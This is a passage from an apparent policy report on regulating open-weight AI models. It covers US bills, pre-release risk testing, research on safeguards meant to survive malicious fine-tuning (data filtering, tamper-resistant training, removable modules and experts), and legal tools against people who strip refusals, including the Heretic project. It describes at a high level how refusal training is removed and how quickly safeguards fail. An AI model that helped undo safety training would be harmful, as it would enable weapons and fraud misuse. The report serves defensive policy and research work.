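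The bill lists the release of weights among the changes to a model that can require a new risk assessment. A company that already sells access to a model could not rely on its old assessment when it publishes the weights. The bill also addresses part of the moving-baseline problem. Developers assessing catastrophic risk may disregard information that is available elsewhere, but not if the source is another general-purpose AI model. That seems to stop a company from excusing its model's dangerous answers because a competitor's model gives the same ones.

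The developer would still decide whether to publish. The bill treats a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that this judgment would be left to companies with a strong incentive to release. The government could intervene only by emergency order, after the Secretary of Commerce determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains that a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day.

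Such an order would extend to fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, which make up most of what modifiers and repackagers produce. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. It probably would not bind a modifier who downloaded the weights earlier and works alone.

Orders of this kind work much better on closed models. Anthropic had to halt access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. If the models had been open-weight, customers could have kept using their copies throughout.

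Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government intervene earlier. Under the draft, the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Developers would also have a duty of care to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks. The Commerce Department could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send its own auditors to test the models (Ya Libnan, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). For open weights, a power to block is far more useful than a power to suspend, if the government uses it before publication. The negotiators had released no text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether the draft would treat open and closed models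 differently.

| Rule or proposal | Models covered | Testing | Power to stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the Commission; open and closed | Mandatory, by the developer | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall | In force, enforceable since August |
| White House framework | Closed frontier models only | Voluntary government review, 30 days | None | Unpublished; extension to open models under discussion in August |
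| FRONTIER Act | Above 10²⁶ operations; open and closed | Developer's own assessment, plus a licensed evaluator for the largest | Emergency order for imminent catastrophic risk | Trahan is revising it |
| Senate draft | Most advanced models; treatment of open weights unknown | Government auditors could test | Government could block, subject to court challenge | Talks stalled in late September |

Neither bill is close to becoming law. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of September, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats then won both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. President Trump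 suggested in September that existing law was enough.

Senator Maria Cantwell's outline calls for independent audits before covered models are released, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their advanced systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Developers cannot shut down models whose weights people have already downloaded, so if the requirement applied to open-weight models, it would amount to a ban on publishing them.

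### Equal tests and the charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's July statement for Anthropic gives two main reasons for applying the same tests to open and closed models, wherever they come from. The first is that a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models would miss the people he worries about, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The second is that nobody should assume in advance that openness favours either attackers or defenders. He fears that in biology it may favour attackers, because a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years to deploy, but he thinks testing should decide which it favours. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training, which would take effect earlier than a release test, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* in November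 2026.

The same test would, however, affect open and closed models differently. If an open and a closed model both prove dangerous once their refusals are removed, the closed one can still be sold behind filters and account checks, while the open one has to stay unpublished. Supporters of open release can fairly say that such a rule burdens them more. On Amodei's reasoning, though, the remaining risks do differ, because the developer of the closed model can monitor it and withdraw it. The argument therefore depends on whether regulators assess the model alone or together with the controls its developer can maintain.

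Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because biological weapons threaten China as well. Until China takes part, the burden of testing falls on the developers who comply, and users can switch to models from those who don't.

Critics see a commercial motive, since closed-model companies stand to gain from tighter scrutiny of open-weight models. The Trump adviser David Sacks is among those who warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competitors (Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). This concern is somewhat plausible because OpenAI's worst-case study drew on its own training methods, internal data and specialist staff, which few smaller developers could match. Trump made nearly the opposite complaint in September,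 writing that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Amodei answers that he would exempt less capable models entirely, including those from startups and universities. Organisations with no model to sell are also asking for binding rules. Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, among others, signed a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by ARI (2026), that calls for mandatory independent audits and for standards set by the government instead of the companies. The letter is about advanced AI in general, not open weights specifically.

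Anthropic has circulated a draft bill. According to The News, it would let a federal judge suspend a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic's drafting of rules for its own industry supports the critics' suspicion, although the high threshold would make it hard to block a competitor's open-weight model. Public funding for the tests would address much of the objection about cost, and using government testers would keep the largest companies from evaluating their rivals' models.

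### How a failing test would show

A model can score below the threshold and may still succeed if an attacker uses it repeatedly. Suppose a rule blocked any model that completed the simulated network attack in at least half of its attempts. Kimi K3, which succeeded once in ten attempts, would pass. Yet if each attempt had a 10% chance, an attacker would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries and about a 90% chance in 22. Ten attempts also give a very imprecise estimate, and the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. In practice, failed attempts may alert the defenders. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking challenges. They note that this many tries may be feasible for someone searching published code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who has to stay unnoticed on a live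 system.

The clearest sign of this failure is that outsiders soon get much higher scores from the published weights than the developer reported. AISI believes its tests slightly understate what open-weight models can do, because it made no special effort to bring out their full abilities. A regulator could commission a second worst-case test a few months after each major release and compare the results with the first. Wallace and colleagues warn that small increases can build up to a dangerous level, so the regulator should also plot the scores of successive releases against a fixed threshold.

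Sometimes a model proves dangerous only after publication, when someone combines it with better tools or finds a more effective way to train it. The developer can then take down the model's page and a government can issue an order, but if copies and altered versions keep circulating, the pre-publication test has failed at its main purpose.

A rule can also work as written without affecting the best available open-weight model, if the rule doesn't cover that model's developer. The strongest open-weight models in AISI's mid-2026 cyber tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were both Chinese, as is Kimi K3. Full compliance by every American developer would not have delayed any of them. The compute cut-off leaves a similar gap as more efficient training reduces the number of operations needed to produce a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act, in the version before the U.S. House of Representatives,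 would let officials raise the cut-off by regulation but not lower it. To detect these gaps, a regulator would have to test the leading open-weight models whether or not the rule covers them, and record how many of the most capable ones fall outside it.

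## Safeguards designed to survive later modification

A developer whose model fails a release test can change the model and test it again. This only helps if the change still works after other people have altered the published copy, which is rarely true of refusal training. Researchers have therefore tried to prevent models from learning dangerous material, or to remove that knowledge before publication. The results are promising for some kinds of scientific knowledge, mostly in small models.

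### Refusing to answer and lacking the answer

Refusal training changes a model's responses but leaves most of what it learned earlier in place, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a virus more infectious may still contain the explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, relays the argument that safety training is often a "wrapper" around existing abilities, and that anyone who removes the wrapper can use those abilities.

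Removing a model's refusals does not give it virology knowledge it never learned. Someone has to teach it the missing material, which takes suitable text, computing power and some skill. Casper and colleagues caution that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make that retraining difficult.

Developers can also try to erase knowledge from a finished model, a technique called unlearning. So far this has mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. Bengio and colleagues report that very little further training can bring it back, and that filtering the training data looks more robust.

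### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes dangerous text before the model learns from it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested it on models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). A program flagged every document containing at least two terms, such as "pathogen", that are common in papers on biological threats. A small text classifier then decided which flagged documents to keep, using less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the total.

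The team then asked the models multiple-choice questions on topics close to bioweapons but fairly harmless in themselves. The filtered models did substantially worse than an unfiltered one, and the team found no loss of ability outside biology.

To see whether the gap would last, the team retrained the models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on these topics. After 10,000 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance. Safeguards added after training had typically failed within several hundred steps.

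This is a big improvement but still a modest barrier. The retraining took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can do this could cheaply train for longer. They expect suitable text to be harder to obtain than computing power. The collection they used, together with its test questions, had cost its creators more than $200,000. But as with removing refusals, only one group has to pay such costs, because it can then share the retrained model with others.

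A finer filter can remove more knowledge with less damage to related subjects. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, since a useful document may contain only a few dangerous lines. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show real dangerous abilities, so they tested the method on medical knowledge instead. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole-document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. On medical exam questions, the token-filtered model did little better than guessing, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, and teaching it medicine afterwards could take far less computing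 power than one might infer from that factor.

Casper and colleagues list OpenAI's gpt-oss as a case where filtering the training data was ineffective. The reason is hard to establish because developers often don't publish how much text they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering.

### Training that makes harmful retraining costly

A developer can also leave the knowledge in the model and try to make the refusals harder to remove. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates harmful retraining, then adjusts the weights so that the model would still refuse afterwards. Simulating a long retraining run before every adjustment takes a great deal of computation. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, which simulates one long run and reuses the result for up to 1,000 adjustments. PATCHER takes 1.6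 to 2.3 times as long as ordinary safety training.

The main tests used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 2,000 steps of retraining on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples. Afterwards, the protected model gave harmful answers to 18% of the requests in one test set, compared with 56% for a model with ordinary safety training. It could still learn a useful task, school mathematics, about as well as the ordinary model. The protection weakened as the amount of retraining data grew and when the retraining differed from what the developers had simulated. In one such case, the protected model gave harmful answers to 71% of requests, barely better than the 76% for ordinary safety training.

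Results like these need outside confirmation. Casper and colleagues observe that papers often report resistance to thousands of harmful examples or more, while independent testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred training steps. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the University of Waterloo study of 21 models, included five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had specially hardened. All five still became harmful while keeping most of their general ability. The team also applied seven hardening methods itself, not including PATCHER, and none reliably withstood its tests. TAR was one of the few methods with any visible benefit, but a model hardened with it scored about 18% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 45% for the original, although 8 points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format.

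### Keeping dangerous knowledge in removable parts

Filtering leaves a model with a fixed gap in its knowledge, and a vaccine laboratory may need the missing knowledge. A developer would have to train two models from scratch to serve both the laboratory and the public, whereas modular training requires only one. The developer adds small parts, called modules, to the network and steers what the model learns about each dangerous field into a separate module. It can then delete the modules before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted users.

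*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, tested a version called GRAM. The team trained a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The virology module, for example, always learns from text about virology, while the rest of the network learns from it only some of the time. Each module can be on or off, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. Deleting a module reduced ability in its field about as much as filtering did, with very little loss elsewhere. In tests on models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the reduction was greater in larger models.

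GRAM also works better than filtering when some dangerous text goes unrecognised. When half of the training text had no label, filtering left the model about as good in the unwanted fields as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. GRAM left it about as good as one 60% of the way through. Roland and colleagues think once a module specialises in a field, it also absorbs much of the unlabelled text on that field.

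The team's retraining test was much milder than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, using about half a million tokens, or roughly 1/600 as many. Roland and colleagues expect that retraining on more tokens would restore some of the missing ability. In its July statement on open-weight models, Anthropic mentions this research as a promising way to make them safer. But according to its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

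GRAM has to be in place from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that works on finished models. REX applies to models with many parallel components, called experts, only a few of which process each token. It adds new experts and trains the model so that hazardous knowledge collects in them and fades from the old ones. The developer then removes the new experts.

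The team tried REX on a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters. The original model answered 83% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, while the version without the new experts answered 32% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. General knowledge scores changed by less than 3 points. After further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary material, the hazardous biology score rose from 32% to 43%. With the best competing unlearning method, it rose from 44% to 78%. Training on ordinary material is a milder test than training on text chosen to restore the missing knowledge, but it still matters because many people retrain open-weight models for innocent reasons.

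| Source | Approach | Largest model | Retraining in the test | Loss of useful ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtering documents | 6.9 billion parameters | 300 million tokens, hostile; substantial resistance | None found outside biology |
| Rathi and Radford | Filtering tokens | 1.8 billion | Hostile; ten times as robust as unlearning | None noticeable |
| *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* | Tamper-resistant training | 1.5 billion in the main tests | 2,000 steps, hostile; partial resistance | Little in mathematics |
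| Roland and colleagues | Modules built in from the start | 5 billion | 0.5 million tokens, hostile; similar to filtering | Very small |
| Jin and colleagues | Removable experts added later | 35 billion | 250 million tokens, ordinary; score rose from 32% to 43% | Less than 3 points |

### What these safeguards leave open

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge can still use it when someone supplies it. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on biology questions when given the relevant passage, and a search tool could supply such passages automatically. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage gains little from the model. That may underestimate the model's help, because experts search better than novices, and a model that knows a field may search better than one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

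Cybersecurity is a harder case than biology because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. Strong coding ability is also commercially valuable, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so developers have good reason not to weaken it. GRAM's cybersecurity module held what the model had learned from research papers, and deleting it does not necessarily remove the model's ability to write an attack program. Roland and colleagues accept that perhaps no method can separate skills that overlap this much.

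These methods would also do little against fraud or harassment. Filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or comply with a harmful request. Modifiers could still publish an uncensored version of a filtered model within hours, and it would still write phishing e-mails. Filtering and modular training can limit what uncensored models are able to do in chosen fields, but they do not delay such models or limit their spread.

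The evidence is weakest for the largest models. The GRAM team and Rathi and Radford both found that their methods worked better as models grew, but neither group tested models above 5 billion parameters, while gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example. The tests also mostly measure factual knowledge or how well a model predicts text, and neither measure shows whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

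### What a regulator could require now

A rule that demanded an irremovable safeguard would amount to a ban on open weights, because no developer could comply. A regulator could instead require a model to stay below a set test score in a named field, such as virology, even after retraining with a stated amount of data and computing power. The developer could choose how to meet this requirement. If the complete model failed but a version without its virology module passed, the developer could publish that version.

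To check compliance, an independent laboratory would need to obtain the weights before publication and do the retraining itself. It should try several kinds of alteration, including some that the developer could not prepare for, since a safeguard that withstands one often fails against another. The test questions should be unpublished, because a developer could pass a public test by removing only the answers to it. The laboratory should also report how much the safeguard reduces the model's general ability.

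TamperBench, a free toolkit, already provides part of the equipment for testing these safeguards. It puts every model through the same set of alterations. Hossain and colleagues excluded results from their comparisons when general ability fell by more than 10%, because a badly damaged model may be of little use to an attacker. Their study covers only whether models refuse harmful requests, but the toolkit can also test models that lack dangerous knowledge.

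Few developers of open-weight models report even a basic test of this kind. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile retraining tests done before release. The developers of Apertus, a family of medium-sized open-weight models, have since run a simpler test, so smaller developers can evidently manage at least a basic check. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they removed the refusals from their own models and asked for instructions for weapons that one person might make at home. The recipes looked realistic, but none that they examined was complete enough to follow or added anything to what is on the web. The test left out biological and nuclear weapons, which the developers considered beyond such a person's means.

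A regulator could also require developers to report which subjects they filtered, how much text they removed and how they checked the result. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering had given precise details. Inspectors could compare the report with a sample of the training data, though only the retraining test would show whether the filter had worked. Before training begins, the rule would have to name the subjects it covers, because a developer that finds a faulty filter after training may have to repeat the whole run. REX might eventually offer a cheaper repair, but it is too new to base a legal duty on.

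After release, the regulator could test the most downloaded altered versions of each model with the same unpublished questions. If these versions scored almost as high as a similar unfiltered model, someone would have restored the filtered-out knowledge and shared the result, and the required level of resistance would have been too low.

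## Rules for people who remove safeguards: provider duties, licences and criminal law

The original developer is responsible for release tests and durable safeguards, but other rules apply to people who modify a model. The European Union treats some of them as providers of a new model, developers such as Meta restrict them through licence terms, and the United Kingdom has created a criminal offence for one kind of altered image model. These rules currently do little to stop people from publishing uncensored language models. The EU's threshold for treating them as providers is far too high to cover them, many licences permit this, and the British offence concerns images.

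### When European law treats a modifier as a provider

The EU AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, but does not specify when someone who alters a model becomes the provider of the altered version. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training computation as an indication of such a change.

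Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2×10²³ operations. The threshold for modifying it would be a third of that, or 2.4×10²³. A graphics card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 76 years to reach it, whereas removing a model's refusals can take minutes.

More ambitious alterations also fall far below the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues retrained a model on about 300 million tokens to try to restore the biology knowledge they had filtered out of it. To count as a provider, the modifier in the example would need to use 5 trillion tokens, almost 17,000 times as many.

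A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate how much computation it took to train the original model uses a fixed threshold instead. The fixed threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original carries systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ otherwise. For the example model, it is about seven times lower than the normal threshold, but the card would still need more than ten years to reach it.

The European Commission set the threshold high to let most developers build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden, according to its *General FAQ*. It expects a modification of that size to produce a significantly different model, with risks that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen. The guidelines say that few modifications may meet the criterion today and describe it as mainly forward-looking.

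Computation is a reasonable guide to how much a modifier has taught a model, but almost no guide to whether the safeguards still work. Removing the refusals from a dangerous model could significantly change its systemic risk, which is part of the Commission's own test, while using hardly any computation. The one-third criterion is only indicative and the guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could in principle treat such a modifier as a provider. However, the Commission describes the threshold in its FAQ as the specific condition for becoming one, and says it will base enforcement on the guidelines. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

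If only very large modifications are unforeseeable, as the Commission reasons, the original developer of a model with systemic risk should foresee smaller ones, including the removal of refusals, and account for them before release. This supports testing altered versions of a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### What a lower threshold would achieve

A threshold low enough to cover uncensored models would also cover a hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own medical terminology and publishes the result. The duties would also do little to stop uncensored models from spreading. For most models, a provider has to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and a modifier has to do this only for the modification. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they carry systemic risk. Someone who removed a model's refusals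 with almost no training data would therefore have very little to report and could still publish the model.

The duties are much more demanding for models with systemic risk. A modifier who became the provider of such a model would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, and assess and reduce its risks. It is hard to see how anyone could meet the duty to reduce risks while deliberately removing safeguards without replacing them. A narrower rule could apply these duties to anyone who publishes a version of a systemic-risk model with substantially weakened safeguards, however little computation the change took. The regulator would need a standard test of refusals before and after the change, and a threshold for how large a drop in refusals counts as substantial weakening.

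Even this rule might not cover people who upload models as a hobby, because the Act applies to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". That can include models given away free. The Act more easily covers a company that commissions an uncensored model, as Venice.ai did, because it treats a company as the provider if it has a model developed for it and places the model on the market under its own name.

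Under the guidelines, a model's provider is the person who uploads it to a hub, not the hub. Regulators who rely on provider duties alone would therefore have to pursue modifiers one by one.

### Licences that restrict use

A developer can license a model on the condition that users keep its safeguards, even where the law allows their removal. Meta attaches an acceptable use policy to Llama 4's licence that forbids intentionally removing safety measures, so a modifier can break the licence without using the model for anything harmful. The policy also bans uses such as spam, impersonation and fake reviews, forbids connecting the model to tools designed to generate unlawful content, and requires users to tell end users about any known dangers of their systems.

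Meta can end the Llama 3 licence after any breach without giving the user time to correct it, according to an analysis by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. Under the Llama 3.1 licence, people who modify a model own their changes, while Meta keeps ownership of its original material. Modifiers cannot give anyone else more rights to the underlying model than they received.

The main weakness of a licence is that enforcement depends on the company that issued it. If a modifier breaks Meta's terms, a fraud victim cannot sue over the breach and a regulator cannot impose a fine for it. Meta has to find the altered model, establish that it came from Llama, identify its publisher and decide that the case is worth the expense. A developer that has lost interest in an old model has little reason to do this, even if many people still use the model.

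The legal basis for enforcing licences is also uncertain. A contract binds only people who accepted it, and someone who downloads a compressed copy from a repackager may never have seen Meta's terms. Copyright would bind that person anyway if it protects weights, but lawyers disagree about whether it does, because weights are produced by a training program rather than written by a person.

Meta has nevertheless relied on copyright since the first LLaMA model. In a notice to GitHub, Meta (2023) demanded that the site cut off access to Meta's material and act against the account holder. Meta also asked Hugging Face to remove a copy. In *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face employee osanseviero reported that Meta described the copy as copyright infringement "or improper/unauthorized use". Hosts can comply with such requests without a court ruling on the copyright claim.

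### What permissive licences leave out

Many open-weight models come with no such restrictions. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences, both written for ordinary software, let anyone use, alter and redistribute a model for any purpose. Apache 2.0 requires people to keep the original notices and mark the files they changed. Both gpt-oss and Mistral-Small-24B are released under Apache 2.0, so the modifier and repackagers of the uncensored Mistral-Small-24B could spread it without breaking any licence term about safeguards.

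Supporters of permissive licences object in principle to restrictions on use. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, insists in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that open source "should mean unrestricted use". If a company can forbid some uses, everyone who builds on the model depends on how that company interprets its own rules, and the rules may also forbid lawful uses that the company dislikes.

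European law may also discourage licence terms that prohibit the removal of safeguards. The exemption from documentation duties applies only to models under a free and open-source licence that allows use, modification and distribution. A developer that included such a term could lose the exemption, depending on how the Commission viewed the term. If regulators want developers to include these terms, they should make clear that developers can add a narrow safety condition and keep the exemption.

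Even a restrictive licence can disappear as people modify and republish a model. A modifier may publish an altered Llama model with a permissive licence or none at all, and a repackager may copy the mistake. This does not cancel Meta's rights, but the next user cannot learn about the restrictions from the model's page. To measure how often this happens, a regulator could sample derived models, identify the parent of each and compare the two licences. It should count breaches of the licence terms separately, because a page can reproduce the whole Llama licence and still offer a model with its safeguards removed.

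### Meta's notice to the Heretic project

In May 2026, a company acting for Meta sent a legal notice about altered versions of Llama to the well-known project behind Heretic, the program that automates the removal of refusals. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc* and AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* summarise the project's public statement. Neither summary specifies whether Meta relied on copyright, breach of the licence or both.

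The project complied at once and removed all Llama derivatives from the repositories it controlled. In a sarcastic statement, it said it was "recanting" the models and noted that 168 models from competitors ranked above Llama on a public leaderboard and that Meta itself faced lawsuits over how it had created Llama.

Heretic itself remained online, and the removal did not cover altered Llama models in other people's repositories or Heretic's versions of models from other developers. Anyone with suitable hardware could use Heretic to make a replacement for a deleted model within minutes. The removal affected people who can only use ready-made models more, but only if no one else had published an equivalent.

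The project also made itself harder to disrupt. It put a copy of its code with a German host, announced more copies and began work on keeping its models available without relying on any single service. In an undated post about its infrastructure, Heretic gave model access its worst rating because nearly all the models were on Hugging Face, with a few on a Chinese hub. Only Weidmann could approve changes to the code. The American public broadcaster NPR reported in May that he was working to keep Heretic available in case hubs removed altered models.

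Weidmann's assessment suggests that pressure on a hub would affect the supply more than a letter to a modifier. It also shows a drawback of small-scale action. Meta's notice removed a few models that were easy to replace, and the Heretic project responded by preparing for stronger measures. It might have done so anyway, since its developers were worried about hostility to uncensored AI in general.

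No published figures show whether the notice reduced the number of uncensored Llama models. A fair test would compare releases of uncensored Llama models with releases of uncensored Qwen models, which Meta's notice did not cover, for several months before and after May 2026. If Llama releases fell while Qwen releases continued at the same rate, the notice probably had an effect. If Qwen releases rose by about as much as Llama releases fell, modifiers had switched to Qwen, and anyone who wanted an uncensored model could still get one.

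### The British offence on image generators

Criminal law can apply to people who never accepted a licence, and the state enforces it. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates an offence aimed at AI tools for generating child sexual abuse images. It prohibits making or adapting a "thing" for creating such images or "facilitating" their creation, and possessing, supplying or offering to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" can be a program, electronic information or a service, which is broad enough to include model weights. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

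The offence did not take effect when the Act became law on 29 April 2026, and the government's legislation website lists it as "prospective", meaning that it has no starting date yet. The law firm DWF says some other parts of the Act took effect on 29 June. A second DWF briefing, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, includes "image generators" among the measures now in force, but lists them under intimate image abuse, so it is probably referring to a separate offence in the Act that covers "purported intimate image generators".

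AI-generated abuse images were already illegal in the UK, but models adapted to produce them were not. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train ordinary image models on large collections of abuse imagery, or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such imagery, found one anonymous page with links to models based on 128 named victims. The factsheet states that the Act's new offence targets people who optimise models for this purpose, not AI developers whose models they misuse.

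Defendants can avoid conviction for this offence by proving that they did not know what the thing was and had no reason to suspect it, or that they were working to prevent or investigate crime. A company that stores a user's upload is not liable if it did not know what the upload contained and removed it promptly after finding out. A hub therefore does not have to inspect every upload in advance, but it must act on a credible report.

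### Could a ban based on purpose cover language models?

Parliament could create a similar offence for language models built for fraud or malware, though existing laws already cover some of this conduct. The Fraud Act 2006 prohibits making or supplying an article, including a computer program or data, knowing that it is designed or adapted for fraud or intending it to be used for fraud. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a comparable offence for hacking tools. Prosecutors could probably use these laws against someone who sold a language model as a phishing tool. A new offence would be useful mainly if it covered other harms or made the purpose easier to prove.

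The image offence might cover a few language models. A model adapted to write instructions for an abuse-image generator could count as a thing for "facilitating" the creation of images, though a court would have to decide. The offence would still require that the model was made or adapted for that purpose.

Purpose is much easier to prove for the image models than for most uncensored language models. A collection of abuse images in the training data is strong evidence of what a model is for, and every image it was designed to make is illegal to possess. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that existing British law covers realistic computer-generated images as well as photographs. The weights of an uncensored language model usually contain no comparable evidence. The same alteration lets the model write a phishing e-mail for a criminal or for a company training its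 staff, and the e-mail is not illegal in itself.

A ban based on purpose would therefore cover misuse-oriented models but not most uncensored ones, including the Dolphin model behind the two hacking tools in the 10a Labs survey. A court could convict the person who built those tools, but the model could stay online for others to build similar ones.

Lawmakers could instead make it an offence to advertise a model for crime. This would be simple to prove, and it would make such products harder for inexperienced criminals to find. But sellers could remove the mentions of crime from their pages and keep offering the same models. The clearest sign of this would be that fewer models were advertised for crime, without a matching fall in downloads of the underlying models.

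An offence could also cover anyone who supplies a model while knowing that some people will probably misuse it. That would cover suppliers of most uncensored models, but it could also cover the original developer of any open-weight model, since developers know that people remove safeguards. To avoid this, lawmakers would have to specify how likely and how serious the misuse must be, or limit the offence to models above a set level of dangerous capability.

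Governments can also regulate language models by placing duties on the services that provide them. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would require AI chatbot providers to protect users from illegal content (Mondaq, *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*, 2026). Regulators would not need to establish why someone altered a model, because the provider would be responsible for its output. The duty would not affect models that people run at home.

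| Rule | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Effect on an ordinary uncensored language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU provider duties | A significant change, indicated by a third of the original computation | European Commission | Almost never apply |
| Llama 4 licence | Removing safety measures or a prohibited use | Meta | Breach, if the model derives from Llama 4 |
| Apache 2.0 or MIT licence | Missing notices | Copyright holder | Altering the model is allowed |
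| UK image-generator offence | Making or adapting a tool for abuse images | Police and prosecutors, once in force | Generally none |

### Anonymous modifiers and other countries

Meta could e-mail Heretic's creator because the project is public and he gives interviews under his own name. Many other modifiers are known only by an account name. A hub may have little more than an e-mail address for them, and getting it through a court order can take longer than it takes a modifier to open a new account. There are also too many modifiers to pursue individually, with over a thousand in the 10a Labs survey alone. It would make sense to start with the few most productive accounts, though others could take over their work.

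Most of these rules also depend on where the modifier is. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever they are based, and some foreign providers must appoint a representative in the EU. The Act covers an American who uploads a model to a hub that Europeans use, if the other conditions are met, but a fine is difficult to collect from a private person who has no property in Europe. The British offence applies to UK nationals and UK organisations acting abroad, but it generally does not cover a foreigner who makes the same model abroad.

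Llama 4's licence does not grant people or companies based in the EU any rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Someone based in the EU who alters one of these models therefore breaches Meta's terms whether or not they remove its safeguards. This gives Meta an additional argument in court but does not help it find the person.

These obstacles make rules for modifiers most effective against people with something to lose, such as a company, a professional developer or a seller who needs to take payments. They may comply without any prosecution. An anonymous hobbyist has much less reason to comply, and a hobbyist's altered model is just as easy to copy as a company's. A regulator can test a rule's effect by recording who publishes the most downloaded uncensored models before and after it takes effect. If anonymous accounts replace companies on that list and total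 downloads stay the same, the rule has changed who supplies the models without reducing their spread.

### Free speech and security research

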